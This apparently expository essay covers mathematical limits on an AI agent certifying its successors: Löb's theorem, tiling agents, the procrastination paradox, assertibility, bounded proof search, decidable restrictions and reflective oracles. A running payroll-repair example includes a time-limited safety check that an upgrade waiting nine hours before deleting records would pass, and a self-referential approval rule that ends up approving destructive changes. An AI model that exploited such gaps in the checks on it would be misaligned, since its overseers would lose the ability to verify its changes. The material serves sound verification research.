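A stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P, including statements about an arbitrary number n. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove T₄ sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five generations the successor uses PA, and any successor that agent approves in this way has to use a theory weaker than PA.

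Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. An agent could combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one, but it would have to give its successor a particular one of them, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and each later successor would get a lower one. Mathematicians can extend the hierarchy much further using infinite ordinal numbers, but no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every such chain of successors ends.

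The successors can also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. For any given height of hydra, PA can prove that the player always wins. It cannot prove this for all heights at once, but T₁ can. An agent that has moved from T₁ to PA can therefore no longer prove that certain programs always halt.

Whether this matters depends on the job. If the operator expects at most 1,000 upgrades, an agent can start with T₁₀₀₀ and approve all of them. Few payroll repairs are likely to need more than PA. But the first agent cannot prove T₁₀₀₀ sound, so the operator has to accept it without a proof from the agent.

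### The procrastination paradox

An endless chain of theories, each proving the next one sound, would avoid the countdown, but if the theories all extend PA, they are all unsound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that every theory in such a chain has only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. A theory with only such models has at least one axiom that is false for the ordinary whole numbers, so it is unsound even if it never contradicts itself.

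An example with a button shows how this happens. There is one agent for each day, forever, and each agent succeeds if it or any later agent presses the button. Each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press it. If the agent finds one within a generous time limit, it does nothing. Otherwise, it presses the button.

Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. Monday's agent can prove Tuesday's theory sound, so it concludes that in the second case a later agent will press the button. Either way, it expects someone to press the button after Monday, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and every agent has proved something false.

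Each agent's trust depends on the next agent's trust, and there is no last agent. A deadline would solve this, because the agent on the last day could not leave the button to anyone else and would press it. A customer who insists that a repair be finished within eight hours sets such a deadline. A reward that shrinks with each day's delay would also help, because pressing the button would then be better than leaving it to a later agent.

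### Two ways to keep the chain going

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for successors to continue indefinitely without using weaker and weaker theories. One attaches a condition to each step of trust. The condition is necessary because of what happens without it when the theories are again numbered T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but each now has axioms stating that the next one is sound. T₀ can prove that raising every theory's number by one in any of T₀'s proofs gives a valid proof in T₁. T₀ can therefore prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ proves about ordinary arithmetic. Since T₀ also has an axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, it proves its own soundness for statements of ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every such statement, including 0 = 1.

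The repaired version weakens the axioms. Theory number n assumes that the next theory is sound only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Any particular n is easy to check, so each theory can still prove the next one sound. But raising all the numbers in an arbitrary proof would require proving that the condition holds for every n. That would prove ZF consistent, which these theories are too weak to do.

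T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent in the way just described, so it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, this is false, and the theorem about endless chains implies that some such falsehood was unavoidable. An agent that used T₀ could do a lot of sound work on payrolls, but it might also wait forever for a program to find that contradiction.

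The other repair, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory leaves unspecified. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves something about κ, then the same is true of κ − 1. Suppose the successor proves that its change will lose no records for κ days. The agent may then conclude that, if κ is greater than 0, the change will lose no records for κ − 1 days. Since the successor starts a day later than the agent, this covers the rest of the agent's own κ days. The successor can use the same theory as the agent, and so can every later successor.

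Löb's theorem doesn't make this theory inconsistent, because the theory never proves that κ is greater than 0. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect and ordinary arithmetic satisfies them. If they hold when κ is some number n, they also hold when κ is n + 1. So ordinary arithmetic satisfies the theory for every value of κ. Unlike the chain that depends on ZF, the theory doesn't commit the agent to any false arithmetic.

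In a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a respondent said that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always tile. The respondent was answering a reader who supposed that some agent far down the chain would discover that κ was too small and have to stop. It is less clear what the guarantee means to the agent, because it covers κ days and the agent cannot know whether that is a thousand days or none. The respondent also noted that the agents known to tile looked for a good enough plan or an improvement on a fallback plan, rather than the best plan.

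### Weaver's self-verifying systems

Weaver's remedy is to replace truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. He adds to an arithmetical theory S a predicate for "is assertible" and axioms for it. One axiom, which he calls capture, is that if A holds, then A is assertible. Another is that "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for each n. Weaver leaves out the reverse of capture, that if A is assertible, then A holds, because adopting it would mean accepting every justification as sound at once, including any that relied on that axiom.

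A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The extended system can then prove that every one of its theorems is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each step of a proof leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the system cannot derive its consistency from the statement that its consistency is assertible.

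Letting the machine act whenever a condition is assertible resolves Weaver's difficult cases. When the assistant proves A, the machine can infer, without reading the proof, that A is assertible. It can infer the same from "A or □A", where □ now stands for provability in the extended system, because A is assertible by capture if A holds and by its provability if □A holds. If the machine proves that the system proves A(n) for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, and so is the claim that A(n) holds for all n.

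The system also has to avoid the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is not assertible by definition, but it is assertible by capture. So L is false, and the system can prove this. In ordinary logic, it would follow from the definition of L that L is assertible. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so this inference fails. Allowing the step from "assertible" to "true" would make the system inconsistent, and assuming that L is either assertible or not would let the system prove that a contradiction is assertible.

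Weaver proves that if S is sound, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical statement and never proves that one is assertible. This is good evidence that acting on assertible conditions is safe, at least for conditions that arithmetic can express. But it assumes that S is sound, which the machine still cannot prove. The machine also never concludes that a repair its assistant reports is safe. Its designers draw that conclusion when they allow it to act on assertibility.

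### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach finds the same problem in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model knowledge and belief. In these logics, □P means that the agent knows or believes P, and the derivability conditions become assumptions about an ideal reasoner. Distribution requires the agent to know whatever follows from what it knows. Internal necessitation, here called positive introspection, requires an agent that knows P to know that it knows P. If the agent can also reason about self-referential statements, Löb's theorem follows.

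The standard logic of knowledge, S5, adds the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. By necessitation, the agent knows this about itself, so Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, true or false. The standard logic of belief, KD45, requires beliefs to be consistent rather than true, but even this is too strong. The agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, so Löb's theorem implies that it believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach finds the same failure in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge and in a system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

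Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms, Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. He shows that any logic that keeps distribution, necessitation and self-reference must either drop positive introspection, so that an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, or stop requiring that knowledge be true and belief consistent. He thinks that giving up the truth of knowledge would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

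Defenders of the standard logics can answer that these logics contain no self-referential statements of the kind Löb's proof needs. Ahrenbach replies that people can understand such statements, and that logicians already add common knowledge, which is self-referential. P is common knowledge when everybody knows P and everybody knows that P is common knowledge. The reply about people is stronger, because logicians have long added common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. Common knowledge doesn't cause the problem that Löb's statement L does, because a statement of common knowledge asserts that people know it, while L makes its own provability the condition for something else.

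Weakening the axioms for knowledge doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs in a theory like PA. The derivability conditions are facts about what such a theory can prove, so a designer cannot drop one while keeping the theory and the usual definition of a proof. Löb-safe logics suit an agent whose knowledge is something other than provability.

### Whether the theorem is really an obstacle

One can accept Löb's theorem and still deny that it prevents an agent from trusting its successor. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that their conclusions are true of the world. It doesn't need to prove this, because the assumption is part of how it uses its theory T, not part of the theory itself. It can treat a successor's proofs the same way, provided that each one it receives is a valid proof in T. The successor can have different beliefs about soundness, or even reason inconsistently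 in private. On this view, a definition of trust is a bad one if it prevents an agent from trusting itself.

One reply is that the assumption that T is sound must affect what the agent proves or does. If the agent adds it to T as an axiom, the result is a stronger theory that the agent cannot prove sound. If the assumption is a rule for acting, such as "act on any valid proof in T", then somebody has to specify how an agent with that rule decides to build a successor. Löb's theorem makes it difficult for an agent to approve, in advance, a successor whose proofs it hasn't seen, though it doesn't prevent the agent from accepting a proof it has in front of it.

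Another reply is that the objection justifies only a limited kind of delegation. If the successor may act only on proofs the agent has checked, it can search for proofs but cannot use its own judgement. The objector can answer that this is still useful, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, and that nobody has shown how to delegate more. The objection also leaves open whether a successor that reasons validly will act on its reasoning as the agent would like, which Löb's theorem does not address.

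The objection seems right about trust but wrong about certification. The coding agent could put its successor behind a small program that installs a change only after checking a proof of Safe(c). When a proof arrives, the agent can follow it and conclude that the change is safe. But it cannot prove beforehand that every change the checker accepts will be safe, because that would again require the soundness of T. It can rely on the checker without a guarantee, as it relies on its own proofs. An auditor with stronger axioms could prove T sound, but could not prove the soundness of its own theory. Another option is to require the agent to prove only that its successor will be right with high probability.

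How much this matters depends on which parts of the agent an upgrade can replace. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for work on tiling agents, accepted that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter was more interested in designs with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. In the payroll example, the theory and the checker would stay the same through every upgrade. The operator would have to decide only once whether to accept the theory as sound, but no successor could improve the theory.

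## Limiting the questions to ones that can be decided

The impossibility results so far apply to methods that must handle every program in an unlimited class, or to theories that must prove all their own theorems true. A method's query class is the set of questions it must answer, and if that class is small enough, a method that always works may exist. The coding agent's operator could set a deadline, allow only a simple kind of agent, restrict the mathematical language of the questions, or limit the length of proofs. Each restriction excludes questions a customer might ask, and the remaining questions can still take too long to answer.

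### Simulating a limited number of steps

With an eight-hour deadline, a simulation can settle whether a repair will pass the tests. An agent can also simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem, which lets a program obtain its own text, to a procedure that simulates any program for T steps. The resulting program simulates its own first T steps, which Cutland called "introspection". They say the limit is necessary because their version of the theorem requires a procedure that always halts. The version with z(x) = f(z, x) has no such requirement, so a program that simulates itself without a limit also exists, but it is useless because its nested simulations never end.

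Simulating a program step by step is slower than running it, because for each step the simulator has to look up the instruction, work out its effect, and update a record of the program's memory. If this takes ten steps, an agent can simulate 48 minutes of its own work in eight hours. If the simulated agent uses those 48 minutes to run another simulation, that one covers 4.8 minutes, and a simulation inside it covers about 29 seconds. After a few more levels, there is no time left to simulate anything.

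The introspection program therefore can't simulate its own run to the end. If it needs s steps to obtain its own text and 10T steps to simulate T steps, its run lasts at least s + 10T steps, and the simulation covers only the first T. A faster simulator wouldn't solve this. Even if simulating each step took only one step, the run would last s + T steps, which is still longer than the T steps it simulates.

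The agent can avoid the nesting by simulating only the part of itself that does repairs, and not the part that makes forecasts. This answers the conditional question of whether the repair would pass if the agent worked on it for eight hours. Each simulated step takes ten real steps, so the simulation takes 80 hours. The agent could instead run its repair routine at full speed on a copy of the customer's files, which takes eight hours, but by then it has finished the job and no longer needs a forecast.

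Similarly, simple agents that simulate each other can go on doing so forever (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a remedy in which each program has a small probability of acting immediately, without simulating the other. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average. This works well if the programs can call each other at full speed. If each level runs ten times slower than the one outside it, every chain still ends, but the average running time is infinite because the rare long chains take so long.

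A deadline also excludes whatever happens after it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a check that looks for programs equivalent to a known dangerous one, but runs them for only a limited number of steps. The check always gives an answer, but for any limit, some program computes the same function as the dangerous one too slowly for the check to catch it. In the payroll example, an upgrade that waits nine hours and then deletes the records would pass an eight-hour check.

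### Trying every case

If the agent doesn't know what it will observe during a job, one simulation isn't enough. Suppose it makes one yes-or-no observation at each step, such as whether a test passed. The number of possible histories is 2²⁰ (about a million) after 20 steps and 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) after 60. A computer that checks a million histories per second would finish the 20-step case in about a second and the 60-step case in about 36,500 years.

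If the successor doesn't exist yet, the agent doesn't know what the successor will do at each step either. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, 20 steps give 4²⁰ histories, about a trillion, which the same computer would take 13 days to check. If no payroll record is lost in any of them, then no successor limited to those actions can lose one in 20 steps. This check is useful for safety but not for predicting capability, because it covers every possible successor, including one that never repairs anything.

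Checking a random sample of histories takes much less computation than checking all of them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies whether an agent will keep accepting correction from its operators. If agents can run forever, no program can decide this for every agent that an attacker might have modified. For a limited number of steps, a randomized method can certify it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The method has a small chance of giving the wrong verdict.

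### Simpler agents

Many histories leave an agent in the same state, so a check can treat them as one. This works especially well for a finite-state agent, which has a fixed number of states and whose next state depends only on its current state and what it observes.

Suppose a payroll log contains the entries "open", "pay" and "close", and an agent must flag every payment made while the payroll is closed. Two states are enough, but a more complicated agent might have 1,000, and a test that defines the correct behaviour might have 50. A program can check the agent by listing every pair of states that the agent and the test can reach together, of which there are at most 50,000. If the agent and the test give the same answer at every pair, the agent is right about every log, however long. So one program can decide, for any finite-state agent and test, whether the agent succeeds at every job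 in an unlimited class.

Such agents can do much less, however. No finite-state agent can tell whether an arbitrarily long log contains as many refunds as overpayments, because the difference between the two can exceed the number of states. The number of states also doubles with each added bit of memory. A computer can list the roughly one billion states that 30 bits allow, but 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The coding agent has billions of bits of memory, so nobody could check it this way even though it has finitely many states.

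Another option is to use a programming language in which every program halts. In one simple design, a program can repeat instructions only in a loop, and it must set the number of repetitions before the loop starts. An agent can then certify, without reading the code, that any successor written in the language will halt. *Pandora's Toolbox* also proves that if a tool halts on every input, the set of inputs on which it halts can't encode the halting problem.

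This guarantee doesn't cover how soon the successor will finish. A program can start with the number 1 and replace x by 2ˣ five times, which gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. If its next loop runs that many times, the program will not finish before the customer's deadline.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the results are right. A programmer can use such a language to write the agent that runs a program p for n steps before each job of length n, so it is still undecidable whether an agent in the language succeeds at every job.

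Such a language also cannot contain an interpreter for itself. With one, a programmer could write δ(x) = gₓ(x) + 1 in the language, where gₓ is the language's program number x, but the diagonal argument rules this out. An agent written in the language therefore cannot fully run an arbitrary successor written in the same language, but it can simulate one for a number of steps it sets in advance.

### Arithmetic with less multiplication

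An agent can also keep its design unchanged and ask only questions it can state in a simple language. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but not multiplication is decidable, meaning that one program can determine whether any statement in its language is true.

For example, suppose the payroll pays $20 an hour for the first 40 hours and $30 an hour after that. The agent wants to know whether everyone who works more than 40 hours earns at least $20 an hour overall, that is, whether

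800 + 30(h − 40) ≥ 20h

for every whole number h above 40. The language allows 30h, because it is h added to itself 30 times. A single calculation answers the question for infinitely many values of h.

The method removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is a whole number x greater than y and less than z" becomes "y + 1 is less than z", which no longer mentions x, and "there is a whole number x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even". At the end, only statements about particular numbers remain, which the program can check directly.

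The language has no way to multiply one variable by another, so the agent cannot ask about hours times rate if both vary. The language also cannot express whether a program halts, so the halting problem doesn't make this arithmetic undecidable. Even so, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision method takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of n symbols, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. But statements as simple as the overtime question take very little time.

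Dan Willard developed theories of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency by giving up only part of multiplication. His theories can verify particular products, such as 40 × 20 = 800, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. This limit matters because repeated multiplication produces large numbers quickly. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, while doubling it ten times gives only 2,048. The usual proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem represents proofs about proofs as very large numbers, and Willard's theories cannot prove that all of those numbers exist.

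If such a theory can prove that every pair of numbers has a sum, it can prove its own consistency only for proofs that are not allowed to establish a lemma and then use it. Pudlák (2016) notes in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that rewriting an ordinary proof in a similarly restricted form can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

An agent also gains little from a theory's proof of its own consistency. As Pudlák points out, such a proof is useless to anyone who doesn't already believe that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. The proof wouldn't show that the successor's conclusions about payroll changes are true either, since that requires soundness.

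### Limiting the length of proofs

An agent that keeps ordinary arithmetic can limit the length of the proofs it asks about. Let T be a theory such as PA, and let Con(n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. There are only finitely many texts that short, so Con(n) can be proved in T by checking them all. The length of this proof grows exponentially with n.

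In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(n). He had shown that any proof of Con(n) in T needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. If ε were 1/2, ruling out proofs of a contradiction up to a million symbols long would take at least 1,000 symbols. Pudlák later showed that for PA, ZF and many other theories, the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) grows only polynomially with n.

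Friedman's bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in T of n or fewer symbols". It is true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. T can derive it from Con(n) in a few steps, so a proof of Con(n) cannot be very short either. Pudlák's bound works because short proofs contain only formulas of limited complexity. T cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given complexity. It can then prove that every line of a short proof is true, and therefore that no line is 0 = 1.

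Any contradiction in T would have some length, and T can rule out each length. T can't combine these results into a proof of its full consistency, because each value of n has its own proof and no finite proof can contain infinitely many others. T also can't have a single proof that Con(n) holds for every n. If it did, it could prove any particular case by substituting the number, which adds only about as many symbols as n has digits. For large n, the result would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows. Pudlák notes that this argument gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

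A general recipe for the proofs doesn't help. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that writes out T's proof of Con(n) for any given n, and T can prove that the program always works. But T would still have to infer "Con(n) holds for every n" from "T proves Con(n) for every n", and Weaver showed that no consistent theory of this kind can always make that inference.

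ZFC has a similar limitation. It has infinitely many axioms, and for each finite set of them, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so it would make one of these sets inconsistent. Yet if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, because each finite set has a separate proof and no single proof in ZFC covers them all.

A fixed limit on the length of the successor's proofs removes the Löbian obstacle for the coding agent in principle. Suppose the successor may act only on proofs of up to a million symbols. The agent can then prove that if the successor has such a proof of Safe(c), change c is safe. Either such a proof exists, and the agent can prove Safe(c) too, or a finite check shows that none exists. Only finitely many changes have proofs that short, so a single certificate can cover all of them.

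But the certificate has to grow with the limit. Suppose T cannot prove that change c is safe. Then the theory formed by adding the axiom "c is not safe" to T is consistent. In that theory, the certificate implies that T has no short proof of Safe(c), which means that the new theory has no short contradiction. Friedman's lower bound therefore also applies to the certificate.

Certifying a successor with a stronger theory may require far longer proofs. Let T⁺ be T with the added axiom that T is consistent. *Reflection principles* reports that the known proofs in T that T⁺ has no contradiction of up to n symbols work by checking every possibility, so their length grows exponentially with n. Pudlák conjectures that no proofs of polynomial length exist. Nobody is likely to settle this soon, since a proof of his conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, that is, that some problems whose solutions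 are quick to check are not quick to solve.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what such conjectures would mean for Ulphia, an imaginary sceptic who accepts only a system weaker than PA. Any proof she accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. She could read a proof a billion symbols long and still have reason to look for a contradiction a million symbols long.

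Some stronger theories need much shorter proofs. Pudlák reports a result by Pavel Hrubeš in which a theory is extended with a true axiom it could not prove, yet it still has polynomial-length proofs that the extended theory has no short contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more natural example, in which the new axiom is a weakened statement of PA's consistency. So an agent may be able to approve a slightly stronger successor using proofs of manageable length.

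### Löb's theorem for limited proof searches

A fixed limit works for one successor, but upgrades often bring more computing power, which allows longer proof searches. The agent would want one proof that covers every limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation, and the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), applies it to formal verification software and theorem provers.

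Let P(k) be a statement about a whole number k, and let □ₖP(k) mean that T has a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols. Suppose T proves, in a single proof, that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k above some threshold. Then, under some technical conditions, T also proves P(k) for every k above some possibly higher threshold. The theorem doesn't conflict with the certificate for proofs of up to a million symbols, because that certificate covers only one limit.

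The theorem affects programs that always halt. One example is a version of the looser approval rule, which accepted every change under Löb's theorem. This version decides on a change c with a search limit k:

1. If c passes a safety check, approve it.
2. Otherwise, search all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that this rule, with this k, approves c.
3. If the search finds one, approve c. If not, reject it.

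Let P(k) be "the rule with limit k approves c". If T has a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols, the search finds it and the rule approves c. T can prove this for every k, so by Critch's theorem it can prove P(k) for every large enough k. Each of these proofs is short enough for the search to find. The rule therefore approves every change once k is large enough, including a change that deletes the whole payroll. With a small k, the rule rejects that change, so testing an early version would not reveal the problem.

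Critch's own example uses two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. For large enough k, two copies of this program cooperate, by the same reasoning that made the approval rule accept every change. They do so even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs.

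Nobody yet knows how large k has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and notes that one of the theorem's conditions still has to be established for a specific proof system. Until someone establishes that condition and calculates an explicit threshold, an operator cannot use the theorem to tell whether a particular agent's proof search is long enough to cause trouble.

### Which questions about the repair job remain

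The table shows what the coding agent can determine under each restriction about one repair job, a list of 200 jobs, every possible job, and the successor.

| Restriction | One job | 200 jobs | Every job | The successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours per job | Yes, by a trial run | Yes, by 200 trial runs | No | Yes for one job or 200, once its code exists |
| Finite-state agent and test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is also finite-state |
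| Language in which every program halts | Only that the agent will finish | Only that it will finish each job | Only that it will finish each job | Only that it will finish |
| Presburger arithmetic | Yes, if the question needs only addition and comparison | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition |
| Willard's theories | No | No | No | Only that its theory is consistent, for a restricted kind of proof |
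| Proofs of limited length | Only if a short enough proof exists | Only if short enough proofs exist | Only if one short enough proof covers every job | Its short proofs are reliable, up to a fixed limit |

The coding agent is a large program in an ordinary programming language, and its repairs can involve any kind of calculation. Of these restrictions, only the eight-hour limit gives the agent a definite answer about the payroll job. But the agent may still change its behaviour after learning the answer.

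## Predictions that remain true after the agent hears them

A forecast can change how an agent works. Suppose the coding agent checks its repairs less thoroughly when it expects to succeed. If a predictor announces a 90% chance of success on the payroll job, the agent skips some checks and its real chance falls below 90%. The predictor could announce a lower figure to allow for this, but then the agent would check more, and the new figure might be wrong too. In the 1920s this regress led to the belief that correct public predictions of economic events might be impossible.

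Two papers from 1954 showed that a correct prediction can exist even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices that depend on what suppliers expect in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters react to the polls.

### Announcements that come true

Let p be the announced probability of success, and let R(p), the agent's response function, be the actual probability once the agent has heard p. The announcement is correct if R(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of R.

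If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal line where actual and announced success are equal, and ends on or below it. The graph must therefore meet the line somewhere. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this conclusion to several forecasts at once, such as one for each of 200 jobs, where each forecast affects how the agent divides its time among all of them.

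Suppose the coding agent's response is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

Suppose an agent relaxes when it hears that it is likely to succeed. It succeeds 90% of the time if the predictor announces a 0% chance of success, and 40% of the time if the predictor announces 100%. If the success rate falls linearly between these points, announcing a probability p leads to a success rate of 0.9 − 0.5p. The two are equal when p = 0.6, so a prediction of 60% remains true after the agent hears it.

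The predictor could also find this number by trial and error. If it announces 0.9, the success rate is 0.45. Announcing 0.45 gives 0.675, announcing 0.675 gives about 0.56, and the figures converge on 0.6. But this doesn't always work. Suppose the response is 1.25 − 1.5p, with results above 1 counted as 1 and those below 0 as 0. The correct announcement is 0.5, but a predictor that starts at 0.6 gets 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Roger Buck had assumed that the theorem needs successive corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a mistake. A predictor that knows R can solve the equation before it announces anything.

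Knowing R is the difficult part. Palacio-Vera points out that the predictor has to know how much its audience will believe it. If the coding agent gives forecasts half as much weight, so that R(p) = 0.9 − 0.25p, the correct announcement is 0.72. If the predictor still announced 0.6, the success rate would be 75%. Even full knowledge may not be enough. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

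### When the response jumps

The theorem doesn't cover the contrary agent, because its response isn't continuous. Suppose the agent works on the payroll job only if the announced probability is below 0.5, and always succeeds when it works. Then it is certain to succeed after any announcement below 0.5 and certain to fail after any other. The graph of R jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no definite announcement is correct.

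Randomising can make a correct announcement possible again. If the agent hears exactly 0.5, tosses a fair coin and works only on heads, then 0.5 is correct. If its work succeeded only 90% of the time, it would need to work with probability 5/9, because 5/9 of 0.9 is 0.5. In effect, randomising fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to responses of this kind.

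An agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong has no reason to choose its action by tossing a coin. The predictor can toss the coin instead if it answers a less precise question, namely whether the agent's chance of success is at least 50% or at most 50%. Suppose it gives each answer half the time. The agent fails by idling when it hears "at least" and succeeds by working when it hears "at most". Its overall chance of success is therefore exactly 50%, so both answers are true.

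However, these predictions are true only of the agent's chance of success before the predictor tosses its coin. Once the agent has heard "at most 50%", it will certainly succeed. The prediction is consistent with the agent's behaviour over many runs, but a customer can't use it to work out what will happen on this one.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extended this idea to all programs at once. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers a program's questions, even if no program could compute the answers. The agent here consults the same oracle that has to predict it, so an oracle for the ordinary halting problem wouldn't help, since it only answers questions about programs that have no oracle.

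Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle O, and that eventually outputs 0 or 1. The program may ask O about any such M, including itself, and any fraction p between 0 and 1. O is a reflective oracle if it always follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may answer at random.

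M's probabilities depend on O's answers, and O's answers depend on M's probabilities, so the rules require the two to agree.

Now let M be a program that uses O to find which output it is more likely to give, then gives the other. By Kleene's theorem, M can obtain its own source code, so it can query O about itself with p = 1/2. It outputs 0 if O returns 1, and 1 if O returns 0. Let q be the probability that O returns 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

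1. If q is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. O must then always answer 1, so q would have to be 1.
2. If q is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. O must then always answer 0, so q would have to be 0.
3. If q is 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and O may answer at random.

Only the third case is possible, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss.

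The oracle loses precision only at the threshold. It always answers 1 when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and always answers 0 when asked the same about 0.51. A program can find any other program's probability to within 0.001 by asking ten questions, each of which halves the range. It can't establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, and M could contradict the oracle only if it got a definite answer at that point.

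To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues in effect consider a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. They revise the table by comparing each program's probability with the threshold in each question about it, and by following each program for one step. Where a program's probability equals the threshold, the revised table may give any probability for the oracle's answer. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that some table is a possible revision of itself, and the answer probabilities in that table define a reflective oracle.

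The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may assign any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 to the program outputting 1, as long as its answers are consistent. For a program that never stops, the oracle may assign any probability from 0 to 1, so its answers don't reveal which programs halt.

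### Why nobody can run a reflective oracle

A diagonal argument shows that no ordinary program can do a reflective oracle's job, even if it can toss coins. If one could, and always halted, a contrary program could run it with different coin tosses, estimate which answer it gives more often about the contrary program's output, and always output the opposite. Because the contrary program always gives the same output, a reflective oracle would have to predict it correctly every time, but the first program would often be wrong.

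Some reflective oracles are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the right value. There may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. Halting is also limit-computable, because a program can start with the guess that another program runs forever and change it if that program stops.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that converges on a reflective oracle. At stage k, the search considers possible answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that breaks the rules. It then tries to extend a surviving set to one more question, and goes back to an earlier stage if no extension works. It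 returns to each stage only finitely many times, so its choices eventually settle. But an operator who stopped it after a year couldn't tell whether its answer about the payroll job had settled. Other reflective oracles are too hard to approximate for any search of this kind to converge on them.

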